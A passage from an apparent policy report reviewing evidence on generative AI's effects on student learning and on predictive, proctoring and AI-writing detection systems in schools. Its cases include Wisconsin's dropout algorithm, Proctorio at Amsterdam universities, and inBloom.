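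*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) is a better test of lasting knowledge. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use ordinary ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and the others could not use AI. Everyone then took a test, and about a week later took another and wrote a new essay, all without help.

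The group with ChatGPT scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on the immediate test. A week later the gap was 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations), and a gap that large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100 if AI made no difference. The immediate gain may be overstated, because students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often. Excluding those who admitted it reduced the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the smaller, later result is more trustworthy.

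Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a likely range from 0.08 to 0.29. Access to AI therefore seems to help a little on average, but a particular product can have the opposite effect. GPT Base caused a loss of about 0.19 standard deviations.

Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026) had 572 students study a new topic with ordinary web browsing, an AI assistant or a more guided AI, and then sit an exam without AI. Access to AI made no overall difference to exam results. The benefits went mostly to students who already had high grades, so AI may have widened the gap between students even though the average did not change. In the Turkish trial, both chatbots narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice but not in the exam.

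### Persistence, enjoyment and critical thinking

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised online experiments with 1,222 people to test whether AI makes people give up sooner. In the first, American adults, some of whom had GPT-5 in a sidebar, worked through 12 fraction problems. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

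After losing access to the AI, participants solved 57 percent of the final problems and skipped 20 percent, while the control group solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could solve three without knowing fractions. This probably left more weak participants in the AI group. A second experiment fixed the flaw by testing everyone before anyone used the AI. This time the AI group solved 71 percent and the control group 77 percent. The AI group skipped 10 percent and the control group 7 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. The evidence that a quarter of an hour with AI lowers unaided scores is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people give up.

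Enjoyment may move the other way. The Middlebury students with ChatGPT rated the task 11 percent more enjoyable than the others did, though this result also falls just short of statistical significance. Both findings can be true, since someone can enjoy working with a tool and be less willing to work once it is taken away.

Teachers' use of AI can also affect students' motivation. FutureEd, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes a draft study, "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", a randomised trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in a chain of private schools in Turkey in spring 2025. Student engagement fell when teachers had access to AI. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the earlier Turkish experiment, suspects that teachers used it to produce homework and lesson plans with very little input. Inspecting how student data is used would not detect this effect, because teachers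 can prepare worksheets with AI without entering any student data.

Evidence on critical thinking is much weaker. Favero and colleagues' 2025 paper cites a study in which people who relied more on AI scored lower on a standard test of critical thinking, but people who find critical thinking hard may turn to AI more often. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of the evidence, concludes that general-purpose chatbots without teaching safeguards can damage critical thinking and lead to overdependence. Microsoft sells such chatbots to schools, so this conclusion goes against its commercial interest.

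Students describe the problem in similar terms. In *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), 49 students at three schools in German-speaking Switzerland wrote essays on whether AI changes what it means to learn. Thirty-nine linked reliance on AI to thinking less. About half described AI they would find useful, such as a tool that asks questions or gives feedback but withholds the solution. When they raised ethics, they wrote about authorship, not privacy. The sample is small and the essay question invited these worries, so the study shows that students recognise offloading but does not measure how often it happens.

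### Why the results differ

Much of the difference depends on whether the AI does the practice or makes the student do it. Contractor and Reyes observe that losses often come from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains from designs that use it as a coach. GPT Base and the Harvard tutor fit this pattern. So does Liu and colleagues' second experiment, in which the 61 percent of participants who used GPT-5 mainly to get answers later solved 65 percent of the problems alone, while those who used it for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group.

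This last comparison is not randomised, because participants chose how to use the AI. Those who had the AI but ignored it solved 89 percent, far more than the control group, which suggests that different kinds of people made different choices. Contractor and Reyes have the same problem. They found that students who had ChatGPT write for them submitted better essays on the day but had no advantage a week later. These students were only 9 percent of those who used AI, fewer than ten people.

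Forcing students to make an effort does not always help. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly gave 334 university students a textbook alone, an AI tutor that opened only after a period of independent reading, or the same tutor without restrictions. Students with unrestricted access did best on the exam, ahead of those who had to read first, so the restriction seems to have made the tutor less effective.

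Ordinary ChatGPT also helped undergraduates in Vermont learn, while a similar chat window hurt learning among schoolchildren in Turkey. The undergraduates had to write an essay and knew that a test would follow, with prize money depending on both. The Turkish students could finish a practice problem by sending one message and copying the reply. The two studies differed in age, task and incentive, and no trial has varied these one at a time. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-generated materials in a university course, concludes that research has not identified which feature of how an AI tool is used determines whether it helps or harms. It proposes one candidate, the burden of judging whether the AI is right. If students have to judge this alone, the stronger ones should gain most, which would fit what Franco and colleagues found.

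Whether students keep the tool during the test can reverse a study's result. If Bastani and colleagues had stopped after the practice period, their paper would have reported large gains from both chatbots. A supplier that advertises higher homework marks may be accurately reporting what pupils achieve with the software, but those marks are not evidence of what pupils can do alone. *Verified, not generated* cites a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, in which ChatGPT improved academic performance on average. That average is evidence about learning only to the extent that the students took their tests without ChatGPT.

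Contractor and Reyes kept study time almost equal, so their trial measured how much students learn from 35 minutes of work. At home, a student who finishes in 15 minutes with AI may spend the other 20 on something else. Students could therefore learn more per minute with AI but less overall, because they study for less time.

Better models are unlikely to remove the problem. They might be better tutors, but they can also do more of a student's work. The trials in Turkey, at Harvard and in Nigeria used GPT-4, a much weaker model than those available now, and GPT Base's frequent mistakes would now be rare. But Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the correct solution to every problem, and people who had relied on it still did worse when working without it. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference between studies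 that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4.

### What short trials leave out

The trials described here lasted from about a quarter of an hour to one term. None followed students through years of daily use, and such a trial would be hard to run because the control group would have to avoid AI outside the trial too. The best evidence on longer use comes from studies without random assignment, which use patterns in existing records to estimate what would have happened without AI.

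Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, analysed up to 30 months of exam and homework records for 26,811 secondary students in one Chinese county. They compared score changes among students who started using AI with those among students who never did. After six months of use, homework scores were 18 percent higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64. Scores on monthly exams taken without AI were 20 percent lower. Losses on the national entrance exams reached 18 percent for college and 24 percent for high school, but only after about two years. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that short studies systematically underestimate the learning loss.

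About four in five AI users did their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that they had the AI do it. The losses were concentrated among these students, while AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. This fits the trials well, but the size of the estimates calls for caution. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations, several times more than in any of the experiments, and by about half that after adjusting for how the researchers averaged subjects. The dates when students started using AI also came from their own reports in a June 2025 survey, and by then only about a fifth had never used it. If some students took up AI because they were losing interest in school, the estimates would include some decline that AI didn't cause. The estimated loss after five months of use also shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent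 by mid-2025, so students or teachers may have been adapting.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses ten years of records from ALEKS, a maths platform owned by McGraw Hill, where most of the researchers work. It compares word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that require moving objects on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems. The fall was 31 percent in high school and 9 percent in middle school, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

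The gap in response times did not appear in supervised placement tests, where students could not easily use AI, so students had probably not just become quicker at word problems. In supervised tests of retention, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by about 25 percent relative to graph problems. That estimate is based on fewer than 7,000 answers, and the true fall could be anywhere from 2 to 44 percent. The researchers could not see whether any particular student used AI, and FutureEd notes that the study does not settle how much AI harms learning.

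The 2026 meta-analysis of higher education found no significant difference between shorter and longer interventions, which seems to contradict Strömberg and colleagues. But the experiments it compared lasted between a few weeks and a term, too short to reveal a loss that takes two years to develop. The observational studies make a slow loss plausible, and the trials show a mechanism that could cause it.

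### Identical data practices, different effects on learning

The Turkish experiment is also relevant to governance. GPT Base and GPT Tutor ran on the same web application and sent students' messages to the same model at the same company. Students logged in to both with credentials based on their student ID, and the researchers kept every message from both. Bastani and colleagues state that the tools differed only in their prompts.

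GPT Base lowered exam scores and GPT Tutor did not, yet a data protection officer assessing them would describe the same data, recipients, storage and legal basis. A check limited to data handling must therefore give both tools the same result, so a school cannot use it to find out which one harms learning. The maths chatbot described earlier gives hints and no answers, like GPT Tutor, but a version that gave answers would have passed the same check.

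The experiment found that GPT Base lowered exam scores and that the other tool had no detectable effect. The Harvard tutor produced gains, but it was tested with different students, in a different subject and against a different comparison group, so comparing it with GPT Base does not isolate the effect of design. The difference within the experiment is enough to support the argument, though, because a school has good reason to avoid a tool that lowers exam scores even if the alternative has no effect.

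A review of data protection alone might slightly favour the tool that harmed learning. Students sent GPT Tutor more messages and spent 13 percent more time with it, so it collected more of what they wrote. Data protection law requires organisations to collect no more data than they need, but here the extra data came from students explaining their attempts, which was part of what made GPT Tutor safer for learning.

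The supplier's description might not have helped either. Both prompts tell the model to tutor the student, so a company could truthfully have called either product an AI maths tutor. The students never saw the prompts. A supplier could rewrite such a prompt overnight without changing where any data go, and a school that reviewed its assessment only when data flows changed would not notice the change.

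An officer who read the law's "rights and freedoms" broadly enough to cover education could tell the tools apart, but only by looking at evidence about learning, such as results from exams taken without the AI. The argument is therefore an objection to relying on data checks, and officers could still use the assessment form to record other risks.

Rules on student conduct would not have addressed the harm either. The Turkish students who did worse were using an approved tool in class, with a teacher present, and had nothing to disclose.

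Rules about design address the problem more directly. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI mentoring that barred the system from giving answers, suggests that the educational value of AI may depend less on the model than on the teaching design and the rules around it. England's product standards now include a preference for hints before answers, which is a reasonable inference from the Turkish result. But Fischer and colleagues found that a restriction that looks sensible can make a tutor less effective, so reading a product's instructions is not enough to judge its effect on learning. That also requires testing students without the product, and testing them again after more than a few weeks.

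## Field studies of dropout prediction, exam monitoring and AI-writing detection

The harm from software that ranks students by risk or flags them as possible cheats depends on what a counsellor, examiner or lecturer does with the result. Testing students without the AI can show whether a chatbot taught them algebra, but it can't measure this harm. The evidence on these systems comes from schools and universities that used them, and from the disputes that followed.

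### A dropout score for every middle school student in Wisconsin

*Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), by the technology news organisation The Markup, traces the state's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) to a budget cut. In 2011 Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction asked for $20 million in grants for struggling school districts. Governor Scott Walker removed the grants as part of a cut of nearly $800 million to school funding, and the department turned to software.

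The system scored the state's middle school students from 0 to 100 on their chance of finishing high school within four years. The department produced the scores like this:

1. It gathered the records of students whose results it already knew. For eighth graders in 2020–21, these were the students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.
2. It trained machine-learning models to link more than 40 facts about those students and their schools to graduation. The facts included attendance, suspensions, changes of school, test scores, race, gender and family income.
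3. It applied the models to current students. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains that a student with a score of 60 resembles earlier students who graduated on time 60 percent of the time.
4. It compared each score with a threshold of 78.5, allowing a margin of error that was usually about 3 points. Students below roughly 75.5 got a red "high risk" label, students above roughly 81.5 got a green one, and those in between got yellow.

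In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared dropout predictions for about 215,000 students with what later happened to them. Each year, about 11 percent of students had a red label and 6 percent a yellow one. Nearly 97 percent of students with green labels graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those with yellow labels and just under 70 percent of those with red.

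The labels sorted students sensibly, but most students with a red label graduated anyway. The Markup reports much the same result, that the system was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. Todd Feathers, who investigated the system for The Markup, explained in PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System* that the state had deliberately accepted more false alarms. That choice is sensible if a false alarm leads to unneeded tutoring, but worse if it makes teachers expect less of the student.

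#### Whether a red label helped

Perdomo and colleagues used a method called regression discontinuity, comparing students just above and just below the line between yellow and red. A student who scores 75.4 is practically the same as one who scores 75.6, but the department advised schools to act on the first immediately and to look at the second only afterwards. If students just below the line graduate more often than those just above it, the most likely reason is the label and whatever followed from it.

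Among 1,888 students within a point of the cutoff for a red label, the label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 2 points to a gain of 11.6. A yellow label instead of a green one raised it by an estimated 2.2 points, with a range from −2.7 to 7.1. A gain of 5 points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the data are also consistent with no gain. The Markup, which had seen the results before publication, reported that the system had no effect, a stronger conclusion than the published paper draws.

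The method doesn't measure effects on students far from the cutoff. A child with a score of 30 might gain more from extra help or lose more from the label. The method also measures only the total effect, so if tutoring raised graduation while low expectations reduced it, the two effects would partly cancel out and neither would be visible. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores. A gain of zero could mean that tutoring failed, that schools offered none, or that they would have helped the same students without the software.

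Other early warning systems have had somewhat clearer results over shorter periods. The US Department of Education ran a randomised trial in 2014 with 73 schools in three Midwestern states. After a year, according to THE Journal's *Study* (2017), 10 percent of students in schools with the system were chronically absent, compared with 14 percent in the other schools, and 21 percent had failed a course, compared with 26 percent. The trial ended too early to measure any effect on graduation.

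#### Two kinds of unfairness

The Markup and Perdomo et al. seem to disagree about whom Wisconsin's early warning system treated unfairly. The Markup found that false alarms were more common for Black and Hispanic students than for White students. Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts* puts the gaps at 42 percentage points for Black students and 18 for Hispanic students.

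Perdomo and colleagues found that the system underestimated nearly all students' chances of graduating, and White students' the most. Among students whose real graduation rate was 80 percent, White students scored around 35 and non-White students around 60. A counsellor working up from the lowest score would reach the White students first, although both groups were equally likely to drop out.

Both findings can be true if they count different things. The numbers below are invented, apart from graduation rates that are close to the real ones for Black and White students in 2019–20:

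| | 1,000 Black students | 1,000 White students |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate on time | 750 | 940 |
| Get a red label | 550 | 60 |
| Get a red label but graduate on time | 360 | 45 |
| Share of graduates who had a red label | 48% | 5% |
| Share of red labels that proved wrong | 65% | 75% |

In this example, Black students who are going to graduate are about ten times as likely as White students who are going to graduate to be labelled red, but a larger share of the red labels given to White students are wrong. Correcting the scores so that students with equal risk get equal scores would move Black students higher on the list for help. If the state kept labelling 11 percent of students red, the correction would also put red labels on more Black students who were going to graduate. Which error to reduce depends on whether a red label mainly helps students or mainly stigmatizes them, and the state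 had no data on what the label led to.

Students who learned about the system from reporters saw it as a stigma. Kennise Perry, who went to school in Milwaukee and thought her schools had probably considered her high risk, told The Markup, "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them." Another former Milwaukee student, in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), thought the state should instead use such algorithms to improve conditions in poorer areas. These interviews show how a few young people felt about labels in general, but most had not known the system existed, so the interviews cannot show what happens to a child whose teacher has seen a red mark beside her name.

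#### What a legal check would have covered

The department gave staff logins tied to their own districts, which is the kind of control over student records that FERPA requires. Parents' right to ask for corrections would not have helped much, because a 60 percent chance of graduating does not become inaccurate when the student graduates. FERPA does not require a prediction to be fair or to help anyone.

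Discrimination law comes closer, since race was one of the inputs. *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023) describes a Center for Democracy & Technology report arguing that existing civil rights laws should protect students from such systems but do not in practice. One of the Center's examples came from the Wisconsin reporting.

A strict data protection review might have raised a better question, which is whether the state needed all this personal information. Perdomo and colleagues built a second predictor that used only facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average income, and tested it on about 40,000 students. Of the 11 percent of students it ranked as most at risk, 68 percent graduated on time, compared with 61 percent of those ranked most at risk by a model that also used each student's own records. Both groups had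 enough room to improve that an intervention raising the on-time graduation rate by 5 percentage points would have produced about as many extra graduates in either.

Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of all its dropouts, so the need was easy to locate. Targeting schools instead of individual students is simpler, but it would overlook some struggling students in successful schools, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming that it would work in a place less segregated than Wisconsin. Still, the concentration of dropouts suggests that the original plan to send money to struggling districts would have targeted much the same need as a system that scored every child.

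The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. It told districts in a letter, which did not mention fairness, that it was pausing the system to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and students.

### Exam monitoring at two Amsterdam universities

The University of Amsterdam closed its buildings in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In May it approved Proctorio for exams that it could not replace with another kind of assessment. Students installed the program in their browser, and it recorded their screen, webcam, sound and keystrokes. It flagged behaviour such as often looking away, having someone else in view, or typing much more or much less than classmates. Staff could then review the recording.

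The university's law faculty, Amsterdam Law School (2020), told students that the data protection officer had advised in favour of Proctorio after a data protection impact assessment. According to *Amsterdam Court Case*, an account from the testing industry, the Dutch data protection authority had also said informally that it had no serious objections to online proctoring.

Two student councils and a student sued the University of Amsterdam over its use of Proctorio's exam-monitoring software, and lost in June 2020. The judges held that the councils had no right to veto how the university supervised exams. As Erasmus Magazine's *Court sides with University of Amsterdam on use of surveillance software* reports, they also accepted that the university needed the data to carry out its public task of holding exams and awarding degrees. Proctorio had signed a contract that bound it to European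 privacy law, nobody watched students live, and the data were encrypted and deleted after 30 days.

The appeal court agreed in June 2021. The judges accepted the university's argument that monitoring was necessary because essays and open-book exams could not test basic knowledge. The students objected to the recording of their rooms, to possible eye tracking and to the chance that staff would watch recordings without cause. The court wanted concrete evidence that these things happened, and the students had little of it. It also held that a video of someone's face is not sensitive data about race unless the organisation records it to identify race.

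Eskens (2021), in *Annotatie bij Hof Amsterdam 1 juni 2021*, a commentary on the appeal ruling, thinks the court too readily treated software in a student's bedroom as equivalent to an invigilator in an exam hall. She adds that if monitoring is necessary because exams test basic knowledge, it should be justified only in a few first-year courses. Her larger criticism is that the case never dealt with the claim that such software disadvantages people of colour. She suspects that the arguments unrelated to privacy are the strongest, but that students find them even harder to prove.

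The university's procedure had another effect that the ruling did not address. The law school explained that trained staff would view the recordings of the 10 to 20 percent of students with the highest "suspicion level". In an exam with 500 students, staff would therefore watch 50 to 100 people in their homes even if nobody cheated. The court had understood that staff would see a recording only after the program had detected markedly abnormal behaviour. Each faculty also chose which behaviour raised the suspicion level, so a law student who consulted a statute book could avoid a flag that a student elsewhere would get. The university made these choices, and inspecting Proctorio's software would not have revealed them.

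#### Robin Pocornie's complaint

Robin Pocornie was a master's student in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam, which also used Proctorio. When she tried to log in to exams in 2020–21, the software sometimes reported "face not found" or "room too dark", and it threw her out of some exams and made her log in again. Pocornie, who is Black, suspected that the face detection worked badly on dark skin. The university rejected her complaint, and she took it to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a public body that judges discrimination cases. The institute cannot issue binding decisions, impose fines or award damages, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022).

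In December 2022 the Institute issued an interim decision in Pocornie's favour. Because she could not inspect the software, the Institute let her rely on general evidence. Both sides agreed that she had had trouble logging in, and academic research showed that face detection generally performs worse on people with darker skin. This was enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which the university had ten weeks to disprove. The university had cited a study commissioned by Proctorio, but the study was not public, and the university's own login data did not properly compare Pocornie with other students. In its press release, reproduced as PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), the Institute said this was the first time anyone had substantiated a presumption of discrimination by an algorithm.

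The final decision, in October 2023, found that the software had not discriminated against her. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023) reports that the university had shown other causes for her login problems, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. The Institute did not blame the university for failing to test the software for bias beforehand, because the university had acted under the pressure of the pandemic and relied on information from Proctorio.

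The Institute did fault the university for leaving her complaint for seven months, a delay it attributed to racial discrimination. In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam apologises and says, more mildly, that it had not treated the complaint "with sufficient care". Earlier, in a written answer published in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's record of official notices, a minister had passed on the university's assurance that it had investigated the complaint very carefully.

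The two decisions are compatible because the Institute first asked whether Pocornie had enough evidence to make the university explain itself, and then asked what had caused this one student's problems. Neither decision established how often Proctorio fails to detect dark-skinned students, and nobody published data that would show this. *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), from the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, treats the outcome as an example of how hard algorithmic discrimination is to prove. That is a fair reading, although a case can also be hard to prove because the suspicion is wrong.

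The case also shows how important the complaint procedure was. The court ruling had covered contracts, encryption and storage, and a university could get all of these right while a student waited seven months for an answer. The AI Act's classification of exam monitoring as high-risk should eventually lead suppliers to provide better evidence of bias, but a university can still ignore a complaint about a well-tested product.

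### AI-writing detectors

Turnitin's plagiarism report shows a lecturer two matching passages, but its AI-writing detector relies only on the style of a text. Neither the lecturer nor the student can check the detector's result directly, because there is no original to compare the text with.

The best-known evidence of bias in AI-writing detectors is now mainly of historical interest. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays and 88 essays by American eighth graders. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61 percent of the TOEFL essays to AI, but they classified the American essays almost perfectly.

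Liang and colleagues traced the difference to vocabulary. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller range of words. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false alarm rate fell to about 12 percent. The study used a small sample of short essays, and Turnitin's detector was not among the seven tested.

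More recent tests have found much better detectors. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas at the University of Chicago compared three commercial detectors and one open-source model on nearly 2,000 passages by people and on AI-written versions of them. The commercial products did far better than the open-source one, which wrongly flagged a large share of the human writing. The best, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, or AI writing for human, on medium and long passages. The passages were texts such as reviews, news articles and résumés, so the test does not show how accurate Pangram is on a second-language student's coursework, or on an essay that a student wrote and then polished with AI.

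People can also be good at detecting AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid annotators to judge 300 articles, half of them AI-written. The majority vote of five people who often used AI for writing was wrong about only one article. Annotators who rarely used AI did little better than guessing. A university that wants lecturers to check a detector's flags therefore needs lecturers who know AI writing well, but has no easy way to identify them.

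#### What a small error rate does

Turnitin says that it wrongly flags fewer than 1 percent of documents written by people, and it has accepted missing around 15 percent of AI text to keep that figure low. If the false-positive rate were exactly 1 percent and 1,000 honest students each handed in one essay, the detector would wrongly flag 10 of them. If each student handed in ten essays a year, it would produce 100 false flags. About 96 different students would get at least one if the errors fell at random, but fewer students would get several each if the detector repeatedly flagged the same writing styles.

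The chance that a flagged student is innocent also depends on how many others cheat. The table adds some students who had AI write their essays to the 1,000 honest ones:

| Students who had AI write the essay | Correctly flagged | Honest students flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 170 | 10 | 6% |
| 40 | 34 | 10 | 23% |
| 20 | 17 | 10 | 37% |

The detector is equally accurate in each row, but its flags are good evidence of cheating only in a course where many students cheat. A lecturer usually doesn't know how common cheating is in the course.

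An average error rate can also hide the fact that one group receives most of the errors. If the detector wrongly flags 0.5 percent of 800 students who write in their first language and 3 percent of 200 who write in a second, it flags 4 students in the first group and 6 in the second. The overall rate is 1 percent, but the second-language writers receive 6 of the 10 false flags although they are only a fifth of the students.

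#### Universities that switched detection off

Several universities have stopped using AI-writing detectors. Australian Catholic University stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025. That October, the broadcaster ABC reported that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90 percent of them related to AI. The university said the figures were substantially overstated but acknowledged dismissing about a quarter of the referrals after investigation, including every one in which Turnitin's report was the only evidence. One nursing student waited six months to clear her name while applying for jobs. The University of Cape Town stopped using AI detection scores in October 2025, and Curtin University in Western Australia disabled Turnitin's detector from January 2026 while keeping its plagiarism check.

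These decisions show what administrators concluded, but they do not measure accuracy. The quarter of cases that Australian Catholic University dismissed may include students who cheated but could not be proved guilty, and the remaining cases may include honest students who gave up. No university can count its false accusations exactly, because it would need to know who wrote each essay. Researchers running laboratory tests know who wrote every text, but the tests do not reproduce the conditions of a real case, such as a tired lecturer, an anxious student and a disciplinary panel. False accusations can also damage students' trust in their university.

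Data protection law barely addressed any of this. Turnitin already received students' essays under contract, so a review of data flows would find almost nothing new. The GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions do not apply, because a lecturer reads the score and refers the case. An essay written at home also fits awkwardly into the AI Act's category for monitoring behaviour during tests. University conduct rules did apply, but they govern what the student did. A detector leaves students to defend themselves with drafts, notes and version histories, a burden of proof that none of these rules had assigned.

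### Who decides, staff or software

In all these systems a member of staff formally makes the decision. The Wisconsin department described its score as a starting point for inquiry, the Dutch judges were reassured that a person reviewed every flag, and universities leave misconduct findings to panels. It is harder to establish whether these people exercise their own judgement.

*Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec, 2026) proposes analysing such systems one decision at a time, asking who can start, veto or override each decision, what options and information that person has, and how long the consequences last. The paper concerns learners and contains no classroom data, but its method is also useful for studying staff. In Wisconsin, schools could set their own risk threshold and ignore any label, but the department's guide for them did not mention that race,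 gender and family income were important inputs. The superintendent of Maple School District recalled that the state "just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" When The Markup told the superintendent in Cudahy about its findings, she said they changed her perspective. Both superintendents could overrule a score but lacked the information to know when they should.

Middle schools in Racine once used the scores to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included moving disruptive students to a separate classroom. The department had built the scores to predict graduation. The software did not prevent staff from using them for discipline, and testing how accurately they predicted graduation would not have revealed this use.

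Staff can also ignore prediction software. About two-thirds of Wisconsin's districts logged on to the state's system at least once a year, according to Perdomo and colleagues. Only 38 percent of the 80 districts that answered The Markup's informal survey said they used the predictions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites an argument that officials may disregard predictions that conflict with their own preferences. A state can therefore pay for a system that takes over decisions in some schools and has no influence in others.

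AI tutors may shift more decisions away from teachers than risk scores do, because they also set the pace and order of a lesson and choose the feedback. Pesek argues that their steady recommendations can gradually move authority from a teacher's expertise to the software's output.

Holstein, McLaren and Aleven (2018) tested part of this argument in an experiment with 343 students and eight teachers in 18 middle school classes. In some classes, teachers wore smart glasses while students worked with an intelligent maths tutor. The glasses displayed symbols above students' heads to show, for example, who was stuck or misusing the tutor's hints. Teachers with the full display spent more of their time with students who had started out weaker, and their classes learned more than classes without the glasses or with a simpler version. The gap between stronger and weaker students also narrowed.

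So the software influenced whom teachers helped next, a decision they normally make themselves, and students benefited. But teachers still decided what to say to each student, and the researchers had designed the glasses with teachers. Eight teachers used the glasses for a short time, so the study cannot show whether, after a year, they would still notice a struggling child who had no symbol above her head.

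## Two systems withdrawn after public opposition: inBloom and England's 2020 exam algorithm

Families can rarely refuse the software a school chooses, so their distrust of it usually stays private. In two cases, public opposition ended a large system. inBloom, an American system for storing student records, closed in April 2014, 14 months after its launch. In August 2020 the British government abandoned the statistical model that set England's A-level grades, four days after students got their results. Both cases predate generative AI, and Ofqual, England's exam regulator, said its model involved no AI. They still help show whether legal compliance secures trust, because the organisations behind both systems had done much of what the law required.

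### inBloom

American school districts kept student records in paper files and in separate programs that could not exchange data. inBloom, a nonprofit, offered a single online database for these records. States and districts would upload names, test scores and other records, and approved companies' software would use these to give teachers dashboards and suggest material for each child. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation funded inBloom with $100 million. By January 2013, nine states with more than 11 million students had joined, though several planned only a small pilot.

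*The Legacy of inBloom* (Bulger, McCormick and Pitcan, 2017) is the fullest history and draws on interviews with 18 people involved. Only one of them, Leonie Haimson, had led the opposition. The history's publisher, the research institute Data & Society, had received money from the Gates Foundation, and McCormick had worked for a contractor on New York's part of the project.

#### The legal position

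inBloom's representatives often answered questions about privacy by saying that the system complied with FERPA. The law's exception for school officials had covered contractors since 2008, and in 2011 the Department of Education loosened the rules further. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued over the 2011 changes. As EPIC (2013) reports, a federal court dismissed the case because neither the group nor its directors had standing to bring it, and did not consider whether the changes were lawful.

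Parents cannot sue under FERPA, so twelve parents in New York City sued under a state privacy law. They asked the court to cancel the state's agreement with inBloom, order the destruction of any data already transferred and require parental consent for any further disclosure. *Judge Dismisses New York Parents' Lawsuit Against inBloom* (Herold, 2014) reports that Justice Thomas Breslin ruled against them in February 2014. The state law lets an agency share personal data when its duties require it, and Breslin accepted that the education department had a reasonable basis for the agreement. *NY Parent Lawsuit Against inBloom Dismissed* (EdSurge, 2014) quotes his view that inBloom could support more security features than the systems local districts were using.

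The opponents found this circular. In NYC Public School Parents' *Justice denied!* (2014), they objected that the judge had treated the disclosure as necessary because the department said the disclosure served its duties. They also wrote that the department had gone more than thirty years without filing the privacy impact statement that state law requires, and filed one only after they sued. This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, the department was not fully compliant when it signed the agreement.

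One trial judge found inBloom lawful under one state's privacy law. Neither court decided whether it complied with FERPA, the main federal student privacy law, so that compliance was only assumed.

inBloom's security was probably better than what it would have replaced. Its product chief and a Microsoft executive both said so, though each had reasons to defend it. Bulger said much the same in Campus Technology's *Autopsy for the Failure That Was inBloom* (2017), where she argued that most current edtech platforms would fail the checklist that critics applied to inBloom.

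#### How the opposition grew

Haimson, who ran a New York group that campaigned for smaller classes, began criticising the project in 2011. She pointed out that Rupert Murdoch's News Corp, then in a scandal over phone hacking, owned most of Wireless Generation, the company that had developed the original design. Opponents feared that companies would use children's records to sell products, and that records of discipline or disability would later harm children's prospects. About 150 people came to a meeting she organised in April 2013, but nobody from inBloom or the Gates Foundation did. At other meetings, according to Bulger and colleagues, short legalistic assurances about FERPA made opponents more suspicious.

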